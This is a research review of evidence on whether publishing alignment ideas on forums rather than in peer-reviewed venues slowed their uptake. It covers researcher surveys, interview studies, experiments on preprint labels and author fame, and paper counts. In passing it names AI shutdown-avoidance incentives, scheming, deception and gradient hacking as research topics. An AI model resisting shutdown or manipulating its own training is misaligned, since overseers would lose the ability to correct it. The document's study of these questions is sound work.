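The largest recent survey measured what worried researchers, not what they knew. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, published in March 2026, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed replies given in June and July 2024 by 4,260 researchers with AI papers on arXiv. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, 9% misinformation and 11% malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

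The question allowed only one main worry, though, so the 3% would not include a researcher who takes existential risk seriously but worries more about fraud. This figure and the 77% in Field's survey who thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks can therefore both be true. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Someone who expects AGI never to arrive has a reason to ignore alignment work wherever it is published.

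Katja Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) that 70% of the researchers they surveyed in 2023 wanted the field to give safety research more priority, about the same share as in 2022. They defined safety research as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so a respondent could agree while thinking only of problems such as biased hiring software.

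None of these surveys reports where respondents learned of an idea. A researcher who knew about instrumental convergence may have read Bostrom's article or *Superintelligence*, followed a link to LessWrong, or heard about it from a colleague. Testing the barrier claim directly would require asking them. If most people who knew the idea had learned of it from reviewed work, even though forum posts on it had been available for longer, that would be evidence for the claim. It would be rough evidence, because people have poor memories of where they first heard something.

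### How researchers reacted when someone explained the argument

Gates presented alignment arguments to interviewees in conversation, so they did not have to find the writing themselves. One question asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the interview, 55 of the 97 called the argument valid. Many interviewees also gave reasons against it, sometimes in the same conversation.

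Common objections included that developers would solve alignment in the normal course of their work, that they would test systems before releasing them, and that alignment does not have to be perfect. Some interviewees pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. Gates also presented the argument that such systems would have an incentive to avoid shutdown. Those who rejected it mostly said that designers would not write an objective that created this incentive, or that humans and other AI systems would monitor the systems. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse.

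These are objections to the argument itself, so a journal's prestige would not have resolved them. A good reviewer might have made an author address them before publication, but interviewees had no reason to mention the lack of review because they heard the argument in conversation.

One result does support the barrier claim. Of the roughly 57 people who had not heard of AI alignment, 30 called the argument valid once Gates had explained it. So before ChatGPT, some machine-learning researchers hadn't heard the argument but were willing to accept it. Better distribution would have reached some of them, though an article in a journal they didn't read would not. However, they may have been polite to an interviewer who plainly took the subject seriously, and Gates's team counted a person as accepting the argument if they called it valid at any point. One person, who was not blinded, did most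 of this coding.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had changed. People who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect than people who hadn't, so the 51% is not the share who were persuaded.

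In the interviews, 13 people said they might be interested in working on alignment, but none of the 11 who answered the follow-up question about work reported any new action. Almost all of the 13 had said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Some of those who were not interested wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. A reviewed paper or a clear blog post could supply a specific question, but neither could supply such examples until there were systems that showed the problem.

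### Which introductions machine-learning researchers liked

In December 2022 Gates described a pilot study, run with Collin Burns, in which about 28 randomly selected authors from three leading machine-learning conferences read or watched introductions to AI safety. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Five of the eight introductions were by machine-learning researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman, John Schulman, Stuart Russell and Paul Christiano. The other three were by Gates, Cotra and Carlsmith.

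The table groups texts with similar ratings, and group 1 is the best. Gates did not include Christiano's talk in the published ranking for agreement.

| Author | Where the text appeared | Author's standing | Approach | Liked | Agreed | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Personal blog | Machine-learning professor | Lessons from the history of machine learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates | Recorded talk | Not an AI researcher | Results of the interviews, with the arguments for risk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
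| Bowman | University group's blog | Professor of language processing | Appeal to colleagues | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Schulman | Alignment Forum | OpenAI co-founder | Dialogue between a sceptic and an advocate | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Russell | Online magazine | Textbook co-author | Short essay | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Christiano | Talk at an effective altruism conference | Machine-learning researcher | Map of the field's problems | 4 | – | 4 |
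| Cotra | Guest post on a blog | Foundation analyst | Analogies and thought experiments | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Carlsmith | Recorded talk | Philosopher at a foundation | Step-by-step philosophical argument | 5 | 3 | 5 |

None of the eight had gone through peer review, so review status cannot explain why some did better than others. The differences among them show that researchers can like, agree with and learn from unreviewed work. Schulman's post came from the Alignment Forum and did about as well as Russell's essay, so appearing on an alignment site did not prevent a text from doing well. The results are not evidence against long reports either, because participants were asked to take in only the first 37 minutes of a talk by Carlsmith, not his full report, and Cotra's text was a blog post for general readers, not the forecasting study.

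An author's standing predicts the ratings fairly well. Four of the five best-liked introductions were by well-known machine-learning researchers, and two of the three least-liked were by people outside the field. The exceptions are Gates, who did well without being an AI researcher, and Christiano, who did badly despite having helped develop a widely used method of training language models on human feedback.

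Style could explain the ratings about as well. Participants preferred technical writing to philosophical writing, and Gates's talk presented data about their own colleagues. In written comments, they asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Lack of peer review was not a recurring complaint.

The wish to hear from AI researchers fits another result from Grace and colleagues. They asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A philosopher who writes about those risks starts at a disadvantage with such readers, and a journal's approval might partly offset this.

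The texts also differed in what they claimed. Steinhardt's posts say little about alignment and make no explicit case for existential risk, whereas Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that AI could be catastrophic. A commenter pointed out that an article unrelated to AI risk could have won this contest, because Gates and Burns measured how much people liked a text, not whether it persuaded them to take the risk seriously. Readers rated Cotra's post about as informative as Schulman's and Russell's but agreed with it less, which suggests that they learned from it and still rejected some of its claims. Mild claims can't fully explain high ratings, since Gates's talk discussed existential risk at length and came second.

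Eight texts are too few to separate the effects of author, style and content, because the machine-learning researchers among the authors also tended to write in the way their colleagues preferred. All the participants read the texts in the same order, and they knew that Gates, whose talk they were rating, was running the study and would pay them. One reader suggested swapping the authors' names and running the study again. Researchers in other fields have run similar randomised tests of the effect of labelling a text as peer-reviewed.

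The study also did not test whether peer review affects what researchers choose to read, which may be where it matters most. Muehlhauser argued in 2011 that busy people use peer review to make that choice. Gates and Burns's participants had agreed to read what they were given, so their ratings measure only how researchers judge a text once they are reading it.

In a smaller test of persuasion, Field's survey randomly assigned each respondent one of four readings: Russell's essay from the pilot, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. With 87 people split across four readings, the test could have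 detected only a large effect. Respondents found Russell's essay the most plausible. None of the four texts was peer reviewed, so this result again reflects the author, the writing and the argument.

### How researchers say they judge unreviewed work

Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), in *Credibility of preprints*, asked more directly how researchers judge unreviewed papers. In spring 2019, 3,759 researchers from many disciplines rated how important 19 pieces of information would be for judging a preprint's credibility. A majority rated eight of them very or extremely important. Seven of these concerned openness, such as links to the data and the analysis plan, or independent verification, such as whether another group could reproduce the result. The eighth was conflicts of interest. Respondents gave less weight to the author's institution and previous work, and the least to anonymous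 comments and simple endorsements.

An early alignment post would have done badly by these standards. The forum displayed votes and comments, many of them pseudonymous, which are close to the signals that researchers valued least. A conceptual essay usually has no data to share or results to reproduce. Publishing it in a philosophy journal would have added a reviewer's approval but no data. An experiment on a language model, posted with its code, could meet most of these standards without review.

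Soderberg and colleagues found that the less respondents favoured preprints, the more they cared whether the author had submitted the paper to a journal. The correlation was modest (−0.26), but it was one of the largest they found. This pattern suggests that peer review would help most with readers who are hardest to reach without it. These readers were a minority in the survey, where about 70% of respondents favoured preprints.

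The sample is also a poor match for the audience that alignment writers wanted to reach. Soderberg and colleagues recruited volunteers through journals, mailing lists and social media. More than a third were social scientists, mostly psychologists, and only 11% worked in the physical sciences and mathematics. Too few came from the arts and humanities to analyse separately, which leaves out philosophers, the natural readers of much early alignment work. But the disciplines they could compare gave similar ratings. On a five-point scale, average ratings of the same cue differed by at most 0.67 between disciplines, while average ratings of different cues within one discipline differed by up to 1.82.

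Soderberg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' stated standards may not match their behaviour. People may report what they think ought to matter, and a researcher who says that open data is essential may still choose what to read by who wrote it. An earlier international survey, cited by Soderberg and colleagues, found that peer review was the most important factor in judging whether research was trustworthy. The two results are compatible, because a person can trust peer review when it exists and look for open data when it doesn't.

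The gap between standards and behaviour may be widest when people are short of time. Hrynaszkiewicz, Novich and colleagues (2026), in *A survey of how biology researchers assess credibility*, surveyed 485 biologists who had served on committees for grants, hiring or promotion. They say such committees have to judge research quickly and are unduly influenced by journal impact factors (measures of how often other papers cite a journal's articles). The team works for PLOS, a publisher with an interest in how people judge journals. If they are right, a professor could tell Soderberg and colleagues that open data matters most but, when rushing through applications, pass over a candidate whose best work is on a forum.

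## Experiments on whether review and author status change readers' judgments

Experiments that randomly vary one feature of a text can show how readers actually judge it, not just how they say they do. The ideal test of the barrier claim would give academics the same alignment essay, tell half of them that it came from LessWrong and half that it came from a reviewed journal, and vary the author's name separately. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Gates and Burns compared different texts by different authors, so their ratings can't isolate the effect of the venue. The closest randomised evidence comes from psychology, finance, computer science and public policy.

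### Telling readers that a finding is unreviewed

Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022), in *Caution, Preprint!*, gave laypeople in Germany and the United States short descriptions of five behavioural science findings, including one that poverty drains people's attention. Some participants read that the findings came from peer-reviewed articles, and others that they came from preprints. They rated each finding from 1 (not at all credible) to 7 (very credible). All five had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*.

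In some versions, participants also learned what peer review is. The table gives the average ratings. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary.

| Participants | Information given with the preprint label | Rated as reviewed article | Rated as preprint | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
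| 204 people in Germany | None | 4.24 | 4.09 | 0.18 |
| 466 Americans | None | 4.73 | 4.58 | 0.14 |
| 113 German students | A paragraph on peer review and preprints | 4.15 | 3.67 | 0.70 |
| 727 Americans, in four groups | "Not peer reviewed", with no explanation | 4.65 | 4.42 | 0.21 |
| The same 727 | A three-sentence explanation | 4.65 | 4.31 | 0.33 |

Wingen and colleagues concluded that laypeople find preprints as credible as reviewed articles until someone explains the difference. But the label alone may have a small effect. In both comparisons that used only the label, readers rated the reviewed version as more credible, and pooling the two gives a *d* of about 0.15, which is of borderline statistical significance. In the last experiment, explaining peer review lowered credibility no more clearly than stating that nobody had reviewed the work.

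An effect size of 0.33 means that about 12 more readers in every 100 would accept the findings if they believed that reviewers had approved them than if they saw the preprint with the short explanation. This estimate assumes that ratings follow a bell curve and that a reader accepts the findings if their average rating is above 4, the middle of the scale. The reviewed version had a mean rating of 4.65 and a standard deviation of 1.00, which puts 74% of readers above 4. The preprint had a mean of 4.31 and a standard deviation of 1.02, which puts 62% above 4. A stricter cut-off of 5 gives 36% and 25%, a gap of 11 percentage points. For the German students, whose *d* was 0.70, the original cut-off gives 59% and 32%, a gap of 27 points.

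A loss of 12 readers in 100 is worth avoiding, but it is too small to explain why a whole profession ignored an idea. The author would still keep about five-sixths of the readers who would have accepted the reviewed version.

Newer studies have mostly found even smaller effects. In *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage* (Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues, 2025), 837 college students and 431 American adults read a news article about research on booster vaccines. A random half saw a version disclosing that the research was a preprint. Readers noticed the disclosure, but it did not directly affect their trust in the article or the scientists, or their intention to get a booster. *Using Preprint Sources in Science News* (Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues, 2025), a related experiment, also found no overall effect. The disclosure seemed to raise credibility among readers who noticed it, perhaps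 because candour looks trustworthy. But the experimenters could not randomise who noticed, and attentive readers may differ from the rest in other ways.

Many readers don't know what "preprint" means. The Publication Plan's *What do the public think of preprints?* (2025) describes a study in which only 30% of more than 1,700 American adults could give a definition that showed some understanding. Excluding students, the figure was 17%.

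Academics know the word "preprint", so these weak results may understate how they would react. In the last of Wingen and colleagues' experiments, the explanation reduced credibility by 0.22 points on average, and by a further 0.12 for each point of above-average familiarity with scientific publishing, measured on a seven-point scale. Someone two points more familiar than average would mark a preprint down by about 0.46. However, academics can also check arguments in their own field, so they should depend less on the label.

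A forum post, unlike a preprint, doesn't look like an academic paper. The little evidence on how academics see blog posts comes from a survey. In *Practitioner-generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research* (2021), 43 researchers rated the credibility of blog posts by working programmers at an average of 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 5. The most favourable respondents cared mainly about good reasoning and gave little weight to data, while the least favourable cared more about data. A philosopher might well accept an early alignment post that an experimental computer scientist would dismiss, but the computer scientist would probably also object to the lack of data in a journal version.

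### Famous and unknown authors

The name on a manuscript can have a much larger effect than a preprint label. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper. The cleanest comparison comes from 313 reviewers who agreed before seeing any name and then received a manuscript showing Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

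| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers also rated the paper's conclusions as better supported by the data when they saw Smith's name, although the data were identical. Some trust in a laureate's record is reasonable, but whether a conclusion follows from the data should not depend on who wrote the paper.

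The 43-point gap between Smith and Inoua is larger than the penalty most authors face. Compared with anonymity, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 26 points, an advantage very few people could ever have. Inoua's name raised it by 17 points, which is closer to what an unknown alignment writer would face. That penalty was smaller among reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua, and their difference from anonymous review could have been due to chance. The experiment also used only one manuscript.

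Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied 500 papers at a computer science conference. They planned for each paper to have two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, by 1.58 for papers from a top university and by 2.10 for papers from a top company. An increase of 1.63 times in the odds would raise a paper's chance of a positive review from 25% to about 35%.

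These estimates may be too high. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that, under plausible conditions, the statistical test used at WSDM finds bias too often when none exists. Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from the scores of reviewers who could not see names, and such scores are noisy. If famous authors do write better papers, noisy scores miss some of the difference, which can then appear in the results as favouritism.

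Other experiments suggest that status has less effect in some settings. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the prestige of the author's country and university, and found little bias. Personal fame may therefore matter more than affiliation, although people may also rely less on status when judging a short abstract. Tomkins and colleagues also describe a trial by the economist Rebecca Blank, who randomised 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review*. Authors from outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. This suggests that reviewers don't automatically mark down outsiders, but a non-academic economist in the late 1980s might have worked at a central bank, so the result may not apply to self-taught theorists on a mailing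 list.

In the most famous study in this literature, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, using invented authors at obscure institutions. The journals detected three, and reviewers turned down eight of the other nine. The result is hard to interpret because the study had no comparison group with the original names, so the rejections could partly reflect how often reviewers disagree about the same paper.

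Most early forum posts had not been peer reviewed, and academics did not know the writers' names. Rewriting a post as a paper could earn it the peer-reviewed label but would not make the writer known, and reviewers who saw an unfamiliar name might reject the paper. The major machine-learning conferences now hide names from reviewers, so an unknown author can have work judged anonymously by experts, which LessWrong can't offer. If obscurity was the main obstacle, anonymous review may be a better reason to submit papers than the label itself, although all other readers see the author's name once the paper is published.

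### How officials judge a source

Alignment lacks an experiment on whether review and author status change readers' judgments. The closest experiment on officials is by the political scientist Carey Doberstein. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016) reports that 701 policy analysts in four Canadian provinces read research summaries on the minimum wage and income tax and rated their credibility. For many of the analysts, Doberstein had randomly switched the names of the organisations behind the summaries.

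Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* gives two examples from the British Columbia experiment. When analysts believed that a report by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, came from the University of Toronto, the odds that they chose a higher credibility category nearly quadrupled. When they believed that a Toronto study came from a left-leaning think tank, the odds fell by 68%. If 25% of analysts would have called a report "very credible" under the think tank's name, quadrupling the odds would raise that share to 57% under the university's.

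This is strong evidence that officials use the source as a shortcut. But Doberstein varied the institution, and officials could have rated the think tanks lower because of their politics. The results are therefore more relevant to who publishes alignment work than to whether anyone has reviewed it. An unreviewed FHI report carried Oxford's name and might have received much of the extra credibility that officials gave academic research. A MIRI report would not have, and a journal article by MIRI staff would have gained only whatever credibility the journal added.

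### Whether delivery matters more than venue

Research has to reach officials before they can judge it. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of bringing research to them. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. An instructor explained the letters, presented the results of several trials without jargon, and handed out a short brief. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

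Researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32% were using such reminders. Attending the session raised the probability by about 10 percentage points, so about 4 more municipalities used them for every 100 mayors invited. The true effect of attending could be anywhere from roughly zero to 21 points.

In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. Officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see a result, and then moved their estimates towards it. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples. The descriptions mentioned only a study's location and sample size, so journal prestige can't explain why the officials changed their minds.

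Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, came closer to comparing documents with personal contact. They randomised 96 US congressional offices working on child and family policy. Control offices received publicly available research materials. The others had a meeting about what evidence they needed, followed by meetings with researchers who had relevant expertise. After about six months, the second group valued research for understanding issues 7% more highly, and 23.3% more of these offices had introduced bills containing research language. (Crowley and colleagues do not make clear whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points.)

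Both groups had access to research, so the contact seems to have made the difference. The outcome was modest, though, because a bill could count even if it only called for a study, and the offices became no more likely to say that research should directly determine policy. Another limitation is that Crowley and colleagues were evaluating their own outreach programme.

Who presents research can also affect how people respond to it, but not consistently. Guedes-Neto's *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence* reports an experiment in which researchers invited nearly 9,000 officials in Peru, India and Tanzania to learn about a website summarising randomised trials. Officials in Peru responded more to American researchers than to local ones, while those in India and Tanzania did not. Telling officials that colleagues had already shown interest made them less interested.

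For policymakers, how findings are delivered probably matters more than where they are published. Few mayors would have found a tax-compliance study in a journal, but those who attended the session heard the findings there. However, none of these trials varied both delivery and venue, and Hjort and colleagues point out that a trusted association of municipalities hosted their session with researchers from well-known universities. The association and the researchers may have given the findings the credibility that a journal would otherwise provide. An alignment researcher without such contacts might need the journal more. A direct test would be to give officials briefings that differ only in whether they cite a forum post or a reviewed article for the same claim.

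### Why a quick rating may not predict adoption

Most of the experiments on labels and names measured a judgment soon after reading, whereas the barrier claim concerns what people did over a decade or more. Outside an experiment, readers also choose what to read, and status affects that choice. Huber and colleagues found that 31% of invited researchers agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 22% when it named Inoua. If an author loses some readers at this stage and others when they judge the text, the total loss is larger than either effect measured alone.

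Later encounters with an idea can shrink the effect of a label. Suppose that 74 readers in 100 accept a reviewed version and 62 in 100 accept an unreviewed one, and that a colleague later persuades half of the rest in each group. The totals become 87 and 81, and the gap falls from 12 readers to 6. A small early advantage can also grow if some of the extra 12 readers cite the paper and their citations bring in new readers.

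Adopting an idea also requires far more of a person than rating it 5 out of 7. Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, simple and uncontroversial. Yet if attending raised use from the control group's 32% to about 42%, about 58% of the municipalities whose mayors attended were still not using it when the researchers telephoned. Researchers who took up alignment in 2012 would have had to spend years on problems that few colleagues recognised, and a reviewer's approval would not have changed that.

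In a randomised test, a funder could pick 40 promising forum posts, pay writers to turn a random 20 into reviewed papers, and five years later count how many outsiders had cited or built on each idea. Turning a post into a paper would change the writing as well as the venue, so the funder would also need a third group of posts that writers had rewritten just as carefully but left on the forum.

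## Counts of papers and citations

Bibliometric studies count papers, authors and citations. They can follow thousands of documents over many years, far longer than the experiments on labels and names. They measure citation well, but reveal much less about who has merely heard of an idea or acts on it in policy. Most of them leave out forum posts, which is the main difficulty for the barrier claim.

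### Why most counts exclude the forums

A bibliometric study usually starts from an index such as Scopus or Web of Science, which lists journal articles and conference papers. Each entry has authors, a date and an abstract in a standard form, so other researchers can repeat the search. A forum post may have a pseudonymous author and no abstract, and its text may change after publication. Peer review also gives researchers a filter, and without it they would have to decide which of several thousand posts count as research.

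Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, excluded even preprints. They argued that unreviewed papers may not represent a research community well, that many preprints later become conference papers and would count twice, and that nobody could find all the relevant ones. All three reasons apply to forum posts too.

Indexes can also miss work published on company websites. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. OpenAlex, a large open index, contained no papers from Anthropic, so the researchers collected research papers and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own sites. With these included, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities.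 Work missing from an index can therefore still be heavily cited, although these companies were better known than forum writers.

### How one exclusion spread

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the safety literature as of 1 November 2023. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a stage in a system's life, from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers, some of them preprints. They kept 383, about one in seven, after dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, had no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

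The number of papers per year had grown since 2016. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which included agents that modify themselves, agents that resist correction, and existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety continues a long tradition of safety engineering, and that people are wrong to associate it mainly with existential risk.

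They also warned that they had left out the "extensive discussions and non-peer-reviewed work" on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and asked readers to interpret the findings with caution. The omission affects their main conclusion, because writers on those forums discuss existential risk a great deal. The search terms also lowered the share of work on existential risk, because "robust" is a common word in statistics and brought in many papers on classifiers that tolerate mislabelled data.

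Not every paper that cited the result repeated the warning. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) told a policy audience that only a very small fraction of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction risk, but did not mention that the review had excluded the forums, where many safety researchers wrote. Kasirzadeh urged lawmakers to target failures they can observe, through measures such as robustness testing and incident reporting. The statement about published papers is accurate, and incident reporting may be a good idea regardless, but a legislative aide could easily conclude from the article that hardly any safety researchers work on extinction.

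The exclusion also applied to a larger dataset. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) expanded their collection to 1,780 safety papers. They recognised that new safety work often appears in preprints and blog posts, so they added preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. But they kept the earlier inclusion rules and cautioned that the dataset might still miss what happens on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

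Some ideas from the forums get into such reviews, but only after somebody has written a paper about them. The 2025 review covers corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction) and mesa-optimisation (when training produces a system that itself pursues a goal). Anyone who used the review to date these ideas would start from the first paper on each and credit its authors. This kind of count would make the barrier claim look true even if it were false, because an idea that nobody had written a paper about would score zero however many people used it.

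### Counting posts and papers together

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is the main attempt to count both forum posts and papers on AI alignment. The researchers collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers, then used an algorithm to sort them into five groups based on numerical representations of their titles and abstracts. They named the groups agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment.

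Most of the foundations work, which tries to clarify basic concepts, was on the forum, while most of the applied work was on arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues thought the foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work. Yet a few people had written much of the foundations work, and its texts had little in common with the applied ones.

Posts tended to cover theory and papers applied research, so a simple comparison of their citations would largely compare those two subjects. The gap between the groups may also partly reflect style, since posts and papers use different language. Kirchner and colleagues counted texts, not citations of posts, so their results can't show whether outsiders ignored the theory.

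The researchers' first count showed fewer alignment papers on arXiv after 2020. They suspected that the reading lists they had started from were out of date, so they trained a program to recognise alignment papers and ran it on arXiv's AI section. Once they added the missing papers, the count rose rapidly instead of falling. Posts and papers were therefore both increasing before ChatGPT appeared.

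### Publishing at the same conferences

Roytburg and Miller studied whether safety researchers work with researchers in AI ethics, a neighbouring field that focuses on present harms such as discrimination. They gathered 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and found that 83.1% of collaborations joined authors in the same category.

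All the safety researchers in this network had published at established conferences, yet most of their collaborators were other safety researchers. Formal publication alone evidently did not bring the two fields together. But co-authorship is a demanding test because, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge, people can learn from work in another field without writing papers with its researchers.

Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, which they take as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors rather than from the divide between the fields. A clearer sign of separation is that chains of up to five steps connected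 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study found a similar pattern in references. They used a language model to read the papers, and it found no reference to the other field in 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers. Nearly all of the works they studied were papers rather than forum posts, so informal publication can't be the main reason authors in the two fields so often fail to cite each other.

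### Safety papers at ten conferences

The most recent count comes from *Whose Safety?*, which covers the main programmes of seven conferences on machine learning and language processing and three on AI ethics.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
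| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers. The conferences had almost tripled in size since 2020, but that explains little of the rise in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2020 share, it would have had about 99 papers in 2025.

Over the whole period, 97.1% of the safety papers appeared at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, almost the same share as for all papers in the sample (97.5%). The safety figure excludes workshops, journals and preprints, so it doesn't show how much of all safety research is in the mainstream.

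These numbers depend heavily on the definition of safety. *Whose Safety?* counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A language model applied this definition to titles and abstracts, and put general work on reliability in a separate class. Roytburg and Miller had used a broader definition. The newer sample included 1,882 papers that they had classified as safety, and only 27% of these met the narrower definition.

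*Whose Safety?* also did not trace where the papers' ideas came from, but its list of topics allows a crude estimate. The topics closest to the concerns of early alignment writing are scalable oversight (113 papers); agent foundations, which is the theory of idealised agents (37); scheming and deception (14); model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave (3); and control, which tries to keep untrustworthy models from doing harm (2). Together they make up 169 of the 2,182 safety papers, or about 8%.

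The true share of papers that descends from forum writing could be higher or lower. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the papers, and each has several origins. Interpretability researchers post on the Alignment Forum, for example, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that similar methods, often called "explainable AI", have existed since the rise of deep learning. Some papers on scalable oversight may not draw on forum writing at all. Finding the true share would require reading the papers and their references.

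Agent foundations is probably the topic closest to MIRI's early work. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and *Whose Safety?* describes it as having almost disappeared. But the number of papers barely changed, from six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. The share fell because the rest of the field grew, and that growth added little to the theoretical work that had depended most on the forums.

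### Why growth after 2022 settles little

A count of conference papers is an awkward test of the claim that informal publication is a barrier to uptake, because it measures formal publication. Some of the new papers may come from outsiders who have taken up alignment, which would be adoption. Others may come from forum writers who have started submitting to conferences, or from machine-learning researchers who now describe their existing work as safety. Telling these groups apart would require checking each author's earlier publications.

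Even a rise among outsiders could reflect better models, more funding or more public attention as well as formal publication. The change in topics suggests that better models contributed. Papers on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while those on attacking, testing or constraining them rose from 18% to 60%. *Whose Safety?* connects the growth in red-teaming and safeguards to the spread of chat models. Formal publication may still have contributed, because someone who wanted to attack a chat model may have got the idea from a conference paper.

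Juric and colleagues found a marked increase in safety research from 2015, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found growth from 2016, the year "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. But deep learning was spreading quickly in the same years, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assume that it caused part of the growth. Juric and colleagues also noted that MIRI had decided, for security reasons, not to publish most of its work, which partly explains its absence from the journals.

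Comparing individual ideas would be more informative than comparing totals. Suppose that an idea available as a paper had 10 citations a year before ChatGPT and 40 afterwards, while a similar idea available only as a post went from 2 to 8. Both would have quadrupled, so the boom would not have favoured the paper, and the barrier claim would have to explain the earlier fivefold gap. If the post had stayed at 2 citations while the paper rose to 40, formal publication might have helped the idea benefit from the boom.

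### How to count citations of forum posts

Academic papers do cite forum posts. The reference list of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) includes at least four, among them a 2019 post on gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. Roytburg and Miller left forum posts out of their data but cited one from the Alignment Forum when explaining what alignment means. A proper count could work like this:

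1. Collect the full text of papers from arXiv and the main conferences, since indexes may drop references to web pages.
2. Search references and footnotes for the forums' web addresses and for their names. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites a post only as "AI Alignment Forum (forum post)", which a search for addresses would miss. Links to the same post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum should count as one source.
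3. Have people read a random sample of reference lists. If they find 50 citations of forum posts and the search found only 40 of them, the true total is about a quarter higher than the search suggests.
4. Separate citations by outsiders from those by people who have posted on the forums or worked for alignment organisations. The researchers should fix this rule before they see any results.
5. Match each post with a preprint of similar date and subject, by the same author where possible, and compare how often outsiders cite them. If a post later became a paper, add the citations of both versions, so that a switch from citing one to citing the other does not look like new interest.

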